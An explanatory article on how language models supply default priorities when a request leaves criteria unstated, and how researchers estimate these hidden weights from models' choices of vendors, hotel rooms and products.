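# The default values AI models apply when a request leaves the criteria unstated

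## What a model has to supply when a request names no criteria

When someone asks a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to choose between options without saying what matters most, the model has to supply the priorities itself. These default priorities can determine which supplier a company buys from, which applicant gets an interview or which database a programmer maintains, and the person asking may never see them.

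Suppose a company asks "Which of these three vendors should we use?" and pastes in the offers. Vendor 1 charges $80,000 a year and delivers 90 percent of orders on time. Vendor 2 charges $95,000 and delivers 98 percent on time. Vendor 3 charges $100,000 and delivers 96 percent on time. Vendor 3 can be ruled out because it costs more than Vendor 2 and is late more often. The choice between the other two depends on whether eight more percentage points of on-time delivery are worth an extra $15,000 a year to the buyer. A hospital pharmacy might gladly pay that, but a shop with three months of stock probably wouldn't.

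The company is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the model acts. Price and punctuality are *attributes*, features on which the options differ. A *weight* is how much a given difference in one attribute counts in the choice, relative to differences in the others, and a *default weight* is the weight a model applies when its principal has stated none. If one of the attributes is price, the weight on another can be expressed as a *willingness to pay*, the most a chooser would pay for a given improvement. A model that recommends Vendor 2 acts as though the company would pay at least $1,875 for each point of punctuality. The request is *underdetermined*, meaning that its stated facts and aims allow more than one defensible answer.

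Some of what is missing is ordinary information, such as whether the model is working for a hospital, but facts alone don't determine what to advise. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) shows this for emergency triage, where the advice depends on both the probability that the patient needs emergency care and how bad a missed emergency is compared with an unnecessary trip to hospital. If a missed emergency is *r* times as bad as an unnecessary trip, it is better to send the patient in whenever the probability exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). That threshold is 50 percent when *r* is 1 and about 9 percent when *r* is 10. Two doctors who both put the probability at 20 percent can therefore give opposite advice without either having made a medical mistake.

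A model given no value for *r* still gives advice, and so behaves as if it had one. Yamin and colleagues found that the implied ratio varied considerably between models and shifted with how much a model reasoned before answering. They argue that no ratio is correct for everyone, since a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic can reasonably want different ones. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's rules for its own models, takes the same view of value judgments generally: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".

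Sometimes a request gives an objective but no attributes to compare. *CritLens* (2026) describes a decision tool that starts from such an objective, for example choosing printers for a remote team. A language model lists four to six main criteria, splits each into finer ones, and compares them in pairs to produce starting weights, which the user can review. A chatbot answering the same question needs to do something equivalent, but it usually doesn't show the user the criteria or weights.

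### The choice as a weighted sum

The standard way to write such a choice down comes from decision analysis. For each option, score every attribute, multiply each score by its weight, and add up:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here each v is the option's score on one attribute, each w is that attribute's weight, and the chooser takes the option with the highest V. In the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a handbook for British officials, scores typically run from 0 to 100 and the weights add up to 1. If one option beats all the others on every attribute, the chooser can pick it without setting weights.

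The formula works only if the trade-off between any two attributes doesn't depend on the level of a third. This isn't always true. For example, a company might pay less for punctuality from a vendor with a large minimum order, because large orders leave the company with spare stock. The formula also lets a good score on one attribute offset a bad score on another, so it cannot express a strict requirement such as "no vendor without a security certificate". Finally, the formula describes only a model's choices, and a model can choose as if it gave price a weight of 0.6 without any such number existing inside it.

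*A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (Venugopal, 2026) gives the example of a request to choose which of two students should get a scholarship. Student A has a grade point average (GPA) of 9.5 and moderate financial need, while Student B has a GPA of 8.7 and severe need. Suppose each student's score is *a* times GPA plus (1 − *a*) times need, where *a* is a weight between 0 and 1 that the request does not specify.

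The request also doesn't supply a scale, which matters just as much. If the model divides GPA by 10 and scores moderate need as 0.5 and severe need as 0.9, student A gets 0.95*a* + 0.5(1 − *a*) and student B gets 0.87*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*). Student A scores higher only if 0.08*a* is greater than 0.4(1 − *a*), which means *a* has to exceed 5/6.

If we rescale both attributes so that the better of the two students on each gets 1 and the other gets 0, A scores 1 on GPA and 0 on need, B scores the reverse, and A wins whenever *a* exceeds 1/2. A committee that announced "merit counts for 70 percent" would give the money to B on the original scale and to A on the rescaled one. A 70 percent weight on the original scale is equivalent to about 32 percent on the rescaled one.

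Changing the list of candidates can also move the threshold, even when nothing about A or B changes. If a third student with a GPA of 6.0, moderate need and no chance of winning is added, rescaling across all three raises B's GPA score from 0 to 0.77, because 8.7 is now close to the top of the range. A then needs *a* above 0.81 to beat B.

So a weight means nothing without its scale. Changing the scales changes the weights, but it doesn't change whether 0.8 of a grade point counts for more or less than the step from moderate to severe need. Anyone who says that a model "puts 70 percent on merit" therefore has to say how merit and the other criteria were scaled.

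Asking "how important is safety?" is a poor way to determine its weight in a decision. British guidance for policy analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, says never to derive weights from importance alone, giving the example of a family car. Safety matters a great deal to the buyer, but if all the cars are about equally safe, it should have little weight in choosing among them. A model that calls safety the top priority and then picks the cheapest car may therefore be consistent.

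Small changes in weight can change the answer. In the same guidance's worked example, which has four criteria, option A leads option C by 85 points to 78.5. If the weight on one criterion rises from 50 to 60 percent and two others lose five percentage points each, C leads by 83 to 82.5. A model whose default weights differ slightly from its principal's can therefore recommend the wrong option when the scores are close.

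### Whether a decisive answer can be neutral

Venugopal conjectures from cases like the scholarship that a language model facing an underdetermined request cannot always deliver three things together: strong correctness, which requires the facts in the request to logically entail the answer; strict non-bias, which forbids favouring any candidate beyond what those facts justify; and decisiveness, which requires the reply to name a concrete choice. Venugopal models the conjecture on the CAP theorem, under which a database spread over several machines must give up either consistent answers or the promise to answer every request when the network between the machines breaks.

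Suppose two answers fit the facts, and the facts don't rank one above the other. A decisive reply names one of them, which violates strict non-bias. It also fails strong correctness, because the facts don't entail that answer. The model can make the answer follow by adding a criterion, such as "grades come first", but unless the principal supplied that criterion, it comes from the model.

This argument is valid, but it is almost a restatement of the definitions. A request is underdetermined when the facts do not entail a single answer, and an answer is strongly correct when the facts entail it, so a decisive reply to an underdetermined request cannot be strongly correct, whether or not it is biased. It also fails strict non-bias, for a separate reason. A model therefore has only two options. It can decide and lose both strong correctness and strict non-bias, or decline to decide and keep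 both. The word "trilemma" is misleading because it suggests that a model could keep any two of the three properties by giving up the third.

As worded, strict non-bias lets a model prefer one student if it states the additional assumption it is relying on. But the proof counts any named choice as a violation, even "Assuming grades come first, A," which the definition allows. Venugopal accepts that the conflict is strongest under strict definitions and that stating assumptions or asking clarifying questions softens it.

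In the conjecture, "bias" means any unsupported selection rule, so a model that always takes the cheapest vendor is biased in this sense, and so is one that takes the first in alphabetical order. Even a fair coin fails the proof's version of the test, because it selects a student whom the facts do not favour. The conjecture implies nothing about prejudice against groups of people, or about which way any actual model leans. It does imply that a decisive answer to an underdetermined request always rests on something the request didn't contain, however well the model reasons.

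Real requests are rarely as blank as those in the conjecture. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, allow for partial information by asking which weightings the principal's instructions leave open. A winner has support only if every one of those weightings favours it. Their illustration compares two replies to the question "How can I get to campus?" One reply gives two options and mentions cost; the other picks one in a few words. The fuller reply wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one permissible weighting, and the short reply wins by the same margin under another, so neither has support. Applied to the vendors, this test already rules out Vendor 3. It would also support Vendor 2 if the company added only that a point of punctuality was worth at least $2,500 to it, without stating an exact weight.

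Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when a model names a winner that the instructions don't support and leaves out the premise that would support it. They gave OpenAI's model GPT-6.1-sol pairs of answers to short tasks, with five criteria and no rule for trading them off. In 400 presentations where the criteria conflicted, it named a winner 44.0 percent of the time, and in 29.8 percent it did so without stating the premise. It got all 400 control cases right, so it could evidently tell when one answer was better or the two were equal. It declined to pick a winner in more than half of the conflicts, so models don't have to supply a silent default, though they often do.

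### Three things a default could be

When a model supplies a weight, people who call it the model's default may mean that it is an estimate of this particular principal's priorities, an average of the priorities of principals likely to send such a request, or a tendency of the model that reflects neither.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) instructs the model to estimate what the user wants from implicit goals, context and the user's history where available. It also instructs the model to assume that users generally have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being". (OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern other matters.) The two instructions are reasonably compatible. If a model has no information about the company asking for a vendor, its best estimate is a summary of what companies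 making such requests want. The estimate and the average can differ once the conversation contains a clue, such as an earlier complaint about late deliveries.

A model that relies on an average must also choose which kind of average to use. If three companies would pay $500, $500 and $6,000 for a point of punctuality, their mean willingness to pay is about $2,333, well above the $1,875 that Vendor 2 charges. A model using the mean would therefore recommend Vendor 2, even though two of the three companies would prefer Vendor 1.

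Another standard is whether a model's choices match the distribution of choices in a population. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) asked 100 Americans and six language models to buy a fruit basket from either a farmers' market for $50 or a chain store for $45. The people chose the market 76 percent of the time. Claude always chose it, and the other five models did so at most 5 percent of the time. These were 2024 models and nobody spent real money, but the results show how a model's assessment depends on the standard. Claude failed to reproduce the human split, yet a buyer who always picks the market agrees with 76 percent of those people. A buyer who picks it at random 76 percent of the time matches the split perfectly but agrees with a randomly chosen person only about 64 percent of the time.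 Arunasalam and colleagues sensibly conclude that an assistant should find out what its own user prefers rather than imitate the spread of choices in a crowd.

The remaining possibility is that a model has a mere tendency, and the evidence for this comes from changes that should not affect its choices. When the same researchers reordered the options in multiple-choice tasks, all six models made substantially different choices, although no buyer's priorities depend on which shop is listed first. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports that models often guess requirements that a prompt leaves out, but do so inconsistently, and that their handling of these requirements is more likely to get worse after a model update than their handling of stated ones. Some tendencies also persist despite instructions to the contrary. Pan and colleagues told six smaller models not to settle conflicts by counting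 which candidate won on more criteria. The models still named winners in some of the conflicts, and in all 577 cases where the choice stayed the same after the candidates swapped places, they chose the candidate that won on more criteria, which amounts to weighting every criterion equally.

If the model recommends Vendor 2 to the shop with three months of stock, the recommendation could be an estimate, an average or only a tendency. As an estimate of the shop's priorities, it is wrong, and it overlooks relevant information if the shop had mentioned its stock. As an average across the companies that ask, it may be fine, because perhaps most of them lose money when deliveries are late, and any single policy will serve some of them badly. If it is only a tendency, it wasn't based on the needs of the shop or of companies in general, and a hospital pharmacy that was happy with the same advice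 got lucky. One answer isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Researchers would need to observe many choices, varying the attributes, the principal and the order of the options separately.

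## How hidden weights are estimated from a model's choices

Researchers estimate a model's hidden weights, called its *revealed weights*, by giving it many choices between invented options and calculating which weights best explain its picks. The approach comes from conjoint analysis, a market-research method. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) explains that this method treats a product as a bundle of attributes and measures how much each one adds to the product's appeal.

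### Designing the choices

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model weighs price against reliability when it recommends a web-hosting vendor. The request shouldn't hint at a priority. "Which vendor should we use?" works, but "Which vendor is the best value?" points towards price.

The researcher then invents vendors whose price and uptime (the share of time the service works) vary independently, which is called a *factorial design*. Real vendors with better uptime usually charge more. If the test copied that pattern, a model that kept picking the expensive vendor might be choosing it for its uptime or because it treats a high price as a sign of quality. The two explanations predict different choices when some reliable vendors are cheap and some unreliable ones are expensive.

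Models often favour an option because of its position in the list, so each pair should appear in both orders. Each question also needs a fresh conversation, because a model can treat its earlier picks as examples to follow.

Each question should also be repeated, because a model may answer it differently the next time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts went against that pair's majority verdict. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-run result with 95 percent probability. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so pairs that differ more in quality should need fewer repeats.

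Finally, the researcher repeats the same choices with a stated priority, such as "0.1 percentage points of uptime is worth $500 a month to us." If the estimate is close to $500, the method can recover a known weight from this model. Comparing the estimates from the two runs also shows whether the model replaces its default weight when its principal states a different one.

### From choices to weights

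In a *forced choice*, the model has to name one of the options. The usual tool for analysing forced choices is logistic regression, which assumes that the probability of choosing A over B depends on the gap between their utilities:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

Here V is the weighted sum from the previous section. The regression finds the weights that make the observed choices most likely.

In an invented example, utility falls by 0.5 for every extra $1,000 a month and rises by 1.0 for every extra 0.1 percentage point of uptime. Vendor A costs $6,000 a month and has 99.9 percent uptime, while vendor B costs $4,000 and has 99.7 percent. Compared with B, A gains 2.0 from its better uptime and loses 1.0 from its higher price, so its utility is 1.0 higher. The model therefore picks A about 73 percent of the time.

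Dividing the uptime weight by the price weight (1.0 / 0.5 = 2) gives a willingness to pay of $2,000 a month for each 0.1 point of uptime. A's uptime advantage is worth $4,000 a month to this model, so the model would become indifferent only if A cost $8,000.

The ratio is safer to compare across models than the weights themselves. A second model with both weights doubled would make the same trade-off more consistently. It would pick A 88 percent of the time, but its willingness to pay would still be $2,000.

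The regression needs a separate term for position, even when the researcher has balanced the order. Suppose being listed first adds 3.0 to a vendor's utility. The model would then pick vendor A 98 percent of the time when A came first and 12 percent when it came second. The average is 55 percent, which makes a clear preference for A look like near-indifference. A position term lets the regression separate this preference from the effect of list order.

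In *scoring*, the model rates each vendor separately, say from 0 to 100, which suits jobs where candidates arrive one at a time. Linear regression then estimates how many points the score changes per unit of each attribute. If the score falls by 4 points per $1,000 and rises by 8 per 0.1 percentage point of uptime, the willingness to pay for that 0.1 is again $2,000. In *ranking*, the model puts all the vendors in order at once. A researcher can treat the order as a series of choices, in which the top vendor beats all the others, the second beats everyone below it, and so on. A version of logistic regression can then be applied to those choices.

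Scores and direct comparisons don't always agree. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that a model used as a judge can give one answer a lower score than another and still prefer it in a direct comparison. In Yagubyan's experiment, the average scores of the two answers differed by 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other, but both models still picked winners when comparing the answers.

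Forcing a model to choose can make it look more opinionated than it is. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when choosing between abstract values such as privacy and truthfulness. The models gave those answers between 48 and 100 percent of the time.

Scores have the opposite weakness in that they can hide small differences. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of answers. In direct comparisons, the model could declare a tie but almost always picked a winner, and its choices revealed real differences in quality between answers it had scored equally.

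Forced choice seems the better starting point for measuring defaults, because a user who asks for one vendor will get one vendor. It can still show indifference if the researcher looks at how often the model picks each option rather than at single answers. An indifferent model should split its picks about evenly once the order of the options is balanced.

### What three models would pay for a hotel room

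Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, used this method on hotel bookings. They took the attributes from a study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel by Masiero, Heo and Pan (2015), which also gave them human figures for comparison. The rooms had a city or harbour view, were on the 10th, 18th or 26th floor, and were priced from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night (roughly US$210 to US$415). They came with or without access to the hotel club, alcohol in the free minibar, a guest smartphone and a refundable booking.

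These attributes make 480 possible rooms, which the researchers paired at random into 240 choices. They told the model that a user relied on it for every decision and that it had to answer with only "A" or "B". In the baseline condition, they told it nothing else about the user.

Reusens and colleagues' main results cover Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Pro, all run at temperature 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer almost every time. The randomness in the regression therefore represents features of particular pairs that the weights don't capture, not chance variation between repeated runs. They also ran every pair again with the rooms swapped.

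The attributes explained Gemini's choices best. On a scale from 0 (the attributes add nothing) to 1 (a perfect fit), Gemini scored 0.92, GPT-4o 0.80 and Llama 0.63.

For example, Gemini's weights were 9.94 for club access and −13.25 for price. The researchers had rescaled each attribute by its standard deviation, a measure of spread, which was about HK$566 for price and 0.5 for a yes-or-no attribute such as club access. Ignoring the minus sign, the value of club access is therefore 9.94/13.25 × 566/0.5, or about HK$849 a night.

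The table shows willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars a night. The first figure in each cell comes from the original order and the second from the swapped order.

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Hotel guests, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
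| Wine and beer in minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

All three models valued the view less than the guests did, and valued club access and a refundable booking much more. This doesn't make the models wrong, because the human figures come from one hotel more than ten years ago, and Reusens and colleagues use them only for comparison. A model booking for a stranger also has a reason to pay more for a refundable booking, because it doesn't know how firm the stranger's plans are.

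Some of the figures are also less reliable than they look. Llama's HK$1,874 for club access is an extrapolation, because the prices of any two rooms in the test differed by at most HK$1,600.

Position also affected the models' choices, and the regression's position term can be converted into money in the same way as club access. For Llama, the first position was worth about HK$960 a night in one run and HK$660 in the other. For Gemini, it was worth between HK$100 and HK$150, a bias that a difference in amenities could easily outweigh.

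The length of a description had a larger effect. The prompt said the club offered breakfast and evening cocktails, and when the researchers removed those details, the value of club access fell by almost half in every model. When they added beautiful boats, famous people and sunsets to the description of the harbour view, the view's value nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two. Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could exploit this. The test doesn't separate wording from content, though. A club that serves breakfast is worth more than one with unspecified benefits, so some of the change may be sensible.

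#### What changed when the model knew something about the user

Information about the user changed the estimates substantially. After the models saw that the user had chosen the more expensive room three times, the estimated value of club access rose 6.4-fold for Llama, 8.5-fold for GPT-4o and 10-fold for Gemini. Three past choices of the cheaper room generally lowered the values. The effect of a single cheaper choice was less predictable, and it raised most of GPT-4o's values.

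The researchers also described the user as a business traveller whose company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. Gemini's value for club access was then HK$92,562 a night, compared with HK$513 for business guests in the human study. Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by the price weight, so it becomes enormous when price barely affects a model's choices, and the HK$92,562 is not an actual price.

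Describing the user as a student on a tight budget had the reverse effect. Gemini picked the cheaper room every time, so there was no trade-off to estimate. Llama and GPT-4o picked it in more than 95 percent of cases, which left fewer than 12 of the 240 choices as evidence about the other six attributes. Some of the resulting estimates were negative, including one for Llama that, taken literally, means it would pay HK$190 to avoid having club access.

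#### Where the method broke down

Reusens and colleagues tested four smaller models but left them out of the main results. These models showed strong order bias, made choices that the attributes barely explained, or had weights that implied a preference for higher prices. Llama 3.2 3B chose the first room every time. Leaving them out was reasonable because their estimates were meaningless, but only three of the seven models produced usable weights.

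Gemini's treatment of the student is a different kind of failure. Gemini consistently followed a rule, "take the cheapest", rather than making a trade-off. In such cases, a researcher should report the rule instead of fitting a trade-off to the choices.

Negative values can also arise when the price weight has the wrong sign. When Gemini's prompt combined the business traveller with three expensive past choices, the model appeared to treat a higher price as evidence of greater comfort. The regression then gave price a positive weight, which made every willingness-to-pay estimate negative. Reusens and colleagues take this as a sign that the method has failed, and they are surely right.

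### Counting which value wins

Many requests for advice have no prices or measurable attributes to vary. For these, researchers can count how often the model chooses the option associated with one value over the option associated with another.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,728 real dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, such as fulfilment or stability, and two of the researchers accepted 92 percent of the 800 labels they checked. The team then grouped 2,288 distinct values into four broad ones: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection.

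GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash each chose between the two options in every dilemma. For any two values *i* and *j*, the *winning rate* is

R_ij = (times the model chose *i* over *j*) / (dilemmas that set *i* against *j*)

A value's overall rate is the average of its rates against the other three. Anything above 0.5 means that the value usually wins.

Benevolence and connection had the lowest overall rate in all three models. Exploration and growth came out ahead of both connection and security, but its lead over achievement was not statistically significant. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5 percent of the choices unchanged, so order can't explain much of this pattern.

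The stakes might explain some of growth's wins over connection, however. Chen and colleagues used dilemmas as people had posted them, without varying how much growth or connection each option offered. If people tend to ask about a major job offer that would mean seeing one friend less often, growth will win frequently even if the model gives both values the same weight. A win rate, such as 0.6, also doesn't measure how much connection the model would give up for a better career.

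The researchers also acknowledge that the method assigns only one value to each option, even though someone might stay in a small town for security, for family and for a job they enjoy. Winning rates are useful for describing what a model tends to recommend on a particular set of questions, but they aren't weights in the sense of the vendor example.

### Are the weights artefacts of the question?

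A sceptic can argue that models have no stable weights and that researchers are measuring the effects of their own questions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that changing a survey's format shifted the cultural preferences models expressed, even though the questions kept the same meaning. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) treats any sensitivity to format as a sign that the model is choosing based on surface cues.

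The clearest case for the sceptic comes from a study of hospital planning. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, asked Qwen3.5 models to choose between ways of running an emergency department. The options differed in average waiting time and in a minor injuries unit's weekly opening hours. The models answered as a patient, a doctor or an operations manager.

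The researchers fitted a logistic regression that included a term for the order of the options, then tested it on pairs not used in the fitting. Most of the choices depended on which option came first. Information about waiting times and opening hours improved the predictions in only two of the six combinations of model and role. In the other four, a researcher could still have divided one weight by the other and published a precise-looking trade-off, but with little evidence that the model was making one.

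Another problem is that the values inferred from a model's short answers may not match those in its longer ones. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the two in five small model families. For the short version, each model chose one of two actions in everyday moral dilemmas, and the researchers inferred its values from those choices. For the long version, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments with its most preferred values first, and the researchers scored each value by how early it appeared. The two sets of values correlated only weakly.

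This result is a warning against drawing conclusions about full reports from one-letter answers. It is weaker evidence that the models lacked stable values, because choosing an action and deciding which argument to put first are different tasks. A person might open with the most persuasive argument but act on a different one. The models also all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and one was inconsistent even between repeated long answers.

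Larger and newer models have trouble too. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a person's preferences to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and asked for dollar values in two ways. One question asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The other asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If someone would pay $300 for one room and $260 for another, the answer to the second question should reflect the $40 difference.

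A single set of values often didn't match a model's answers. The best-fitting set for each model missed them by 2 to 6 percent of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 percent for hotels. In 2 to 12.5 percent of the comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two questions clearly favoured opposite offers.

These results suggest that asking a model for its willingness to pay isn't a reliable shortcut to estimating its values. They don't directly undermine the hotel-room estimates of Reusens and colleagues, who inferred values from choices and never asked for a dollar figure. Ford and colleagues also point out that people are inconsistent about prices. Their study had no human data to show whether the models were worse.

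#### Replies to the sceptic

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons behind most of the measured inconsistency often matter least for recovering the overall ranking. This fits the logistic model, in which even an AI model with perfectly stable weights should pick each of two vendors about half the time if their utilities are almost equal.

Near-ties can't explain everything, though. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven models on four sets of comparisons and found cycles in their choices. In one moral dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The cycles remained among questions with the same wording and order, and were too large to be random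 noise around a single ranking.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model may switch between several internally consistent rankings. In most cases, a regression that allowed for several rankings predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as one that assumed a single ranking. But several rankings also appeared when the questions were factual. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 American cities by population in some of its rankings and 41st in another. Several rankings can therefore reflect confusion as well as competing values.

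An average weight can mislead when a model applies different criteria in different conversations. Suppose a model picks the cheapest vendor in half its conversations and the most reliable vendor in the other half. Whenever the reliable vendor costs more, the model will choose it 50 percent of the time, whatever the difference in price. A standard regression on those pairs would suggest that price has no effect on the model's choices, even though price decides half of them.

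#### Cut-offs that look like trade-offs

A simple regression also assumes that each extra unit of an attribute counts the same, but a model might use a cut-off. A model that rejects every vendor below 99.8 percent uptime and then picks the cheapest one left will pay almost anything to reach 99.8 percent and nothing more to exceed it. A single figure of $2,000 per 0.1 point would understate the value the model places on reaching the cut-off and overstate the value it places on going beyond it. Estimating a separate weight for each level of uptime would show the jump.

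*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) used a points game to look for gradual trade-offs and cut-offs. Models could choose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, but in most versions choosing 3 brought a penalty such as less computing power or shutdown. The researchers raised the penalty's severity from 0 to 10 and ran each level 50 times. They then used logistic regression to find the *switching point*, the severity at which the model was equally likely to take the full points or give some up.

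Of 48 combinations of model and scenario, 26 showed no detectable trade-off and only 5 showed a coherent one. The prompt told each model that its goal was to maximise points, so a model that always chose 3 may just have followed the instruction. The 26 null results therefore don't prove that models have no weights. The experiment shows how a switching point works, but it isn't a good test of what models do when nobody has stated a goal.

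### When a pattern counts as a default

The evidence supports the sceptic about some models and tasks but not others, so each proposed default needs its own tests. First, the attributes should predict choices that weren't used to fit the regression, and do so better than position alone. Boresta and colleagues ran this test, but Reusens and colleagues did not, because they wanted to explain the models' choices rather than predict new ones.

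Changes that leave the options the same, such as reordering or paraphrasing them, also shouldn't shift the weight enough to change the recommendation. In the vendor example, A charges an extra $1,000 for each 0.1 point of uptime. If different versions of the question give estimates between $1,500 and $2,500, A wins in all of them. If the estimates run from $500 to $2,500, the recommendation could depend on the wording.

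The test should use the same format that people will use, because a weight estimated from one-letter answers may not carry over to a long report. If a cut-off or a fixed rule predicts the model's choices better than a weighted sum does, the default is that cut-off or rule.

Finally, a pattern counts as a default only if it changes when the principal states a different priority. A model told that 0.1 point of uptime is worth only $500 to the company should recommend vendor B. If it keeps recommending A, it has a fixed tendency. The hotel experiment tested this only in part, because the model could infer from the descriptions of the student and the business traveller which way to shift its choices, but not how much a refund or a view was worth.

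On the available evidence, Gemini-3.1-Pro's weight on a refundable booking is the best candidate for a default in the hotel experiment. It was worth HK$439 with the rooms in one order and HK$403 in the other, and Gemini's estimates generally changed little when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions. Gemini's weight on club access is less reliable because it depended heavily on the description. Llama's weight on the harbour view is too unstable to call a default, since it fell from HK$511 to HK$193 when the rooms swapped places.

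## Price, ratings and other values in choices of products and suppliers

When nobody states a priority, most of the models in the studies below buy the product with the better customer rating, or the cheaper one if the ratings are equal. They differ widely in how much more they would pay for a better rating and in how easily list position and sales talk sway them. Nearly all of this evidence comes from online shopping, so much less is known about how models choose suppliers for a business.

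### Two products and no stated preference

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models acting as shoppers. Their system, ABxLab, sits between a model and a website and alters the pages before the model reads them. In each trial, the model had two product pages open, for example for two pairs of headphones, and received the instruction "Add the best product from the open tabs to the shopping cart." It received the pages as text without pictures and had no information about the buyer.

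The main trials used 50 pairs of products, each pair from a single category. Ratings within a pair differed by at most 10 points out of 100, and the more expensive product cost at most 50 percent more. In two-thirds of the trials, one product also carried a line of promotional text such as "This product is a best seller!" For comparison, 30 people each made 50 choices from the same pairs.

The table gives the results for six of the models. Each figure is the chance of choosing the product with the feature minus the chance of choosing the other one, in percentage points. A figure of 60 means roughly an 80–20 split. An asterisk marks a figure that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

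| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Promotional text | Promotional text, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4* | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4* | 9.7 |
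| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9* | −0.9* | 1.3* | 0.5* | 0.0* |
| People | 5.0* | 9.4* | – | 9.9 | – |

A higher rating was worth more than 30 points in 14 of the 17 models. A lower price had a significant effect in 13 of them, ranging from 15 to 34 points. Among the people, only promotional text had a significant effect.

Cherep and colleagues conclude that the models are "strongly biased choosers", far more sensitive than humans to the same cues. The gap is real, but the comparison exaggerates it because the human figures are averages over 30 people, whose opposing preferences may cancel out. Each model's figures come from one chooser answering repeatedly. A single person who shops mainly on price could easily show a price effect as large as GPT-5's.

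The word "best" also matters because it suggests a judgment of quality, and the rating is the most obvious summary of quality on the page. A buyer might reasonably want the better-rated headphones. But the researchers point out that customer ratings often correspond poorly to objective measures of quality, so a model that chooses by rating is making a substantive assumption on the buyer's behalf.

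### What a tenth of a star is worth

Those trials show which product a model chooses, but not how much more it would pay for a better rating. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, estimated this with a mock online store called ACES. The model saw a screenshot of eight competing products in two rows of four. The researchers took the products from real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines.

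The prompt said the buyer had given no particular requirements and asked for something that would work well for "a typical person". A model that followed this instruction was estimating a typical buyer's priorities, so the results don't show what it would do with no guidance.

For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page by shuffling the products and randomly changing their prices, ratings, review counts and labels. They then used a form of logistic regression for choices among several options to estimate how much weight Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave each factor.

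The regression uses the logarithm of price, so trade-offs can be stated as percentage changes in price. For Claude, an extra 0.1 stars adds 0.491 to a product's utility, and the weight on log price is −1.623. An extra 0.1 stars therefore offsets a 35 percent price increase (e^(0.491/1.623) ≈ 1.35).

| Change to a product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 more stars | +35% | +67% | +28% |
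| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

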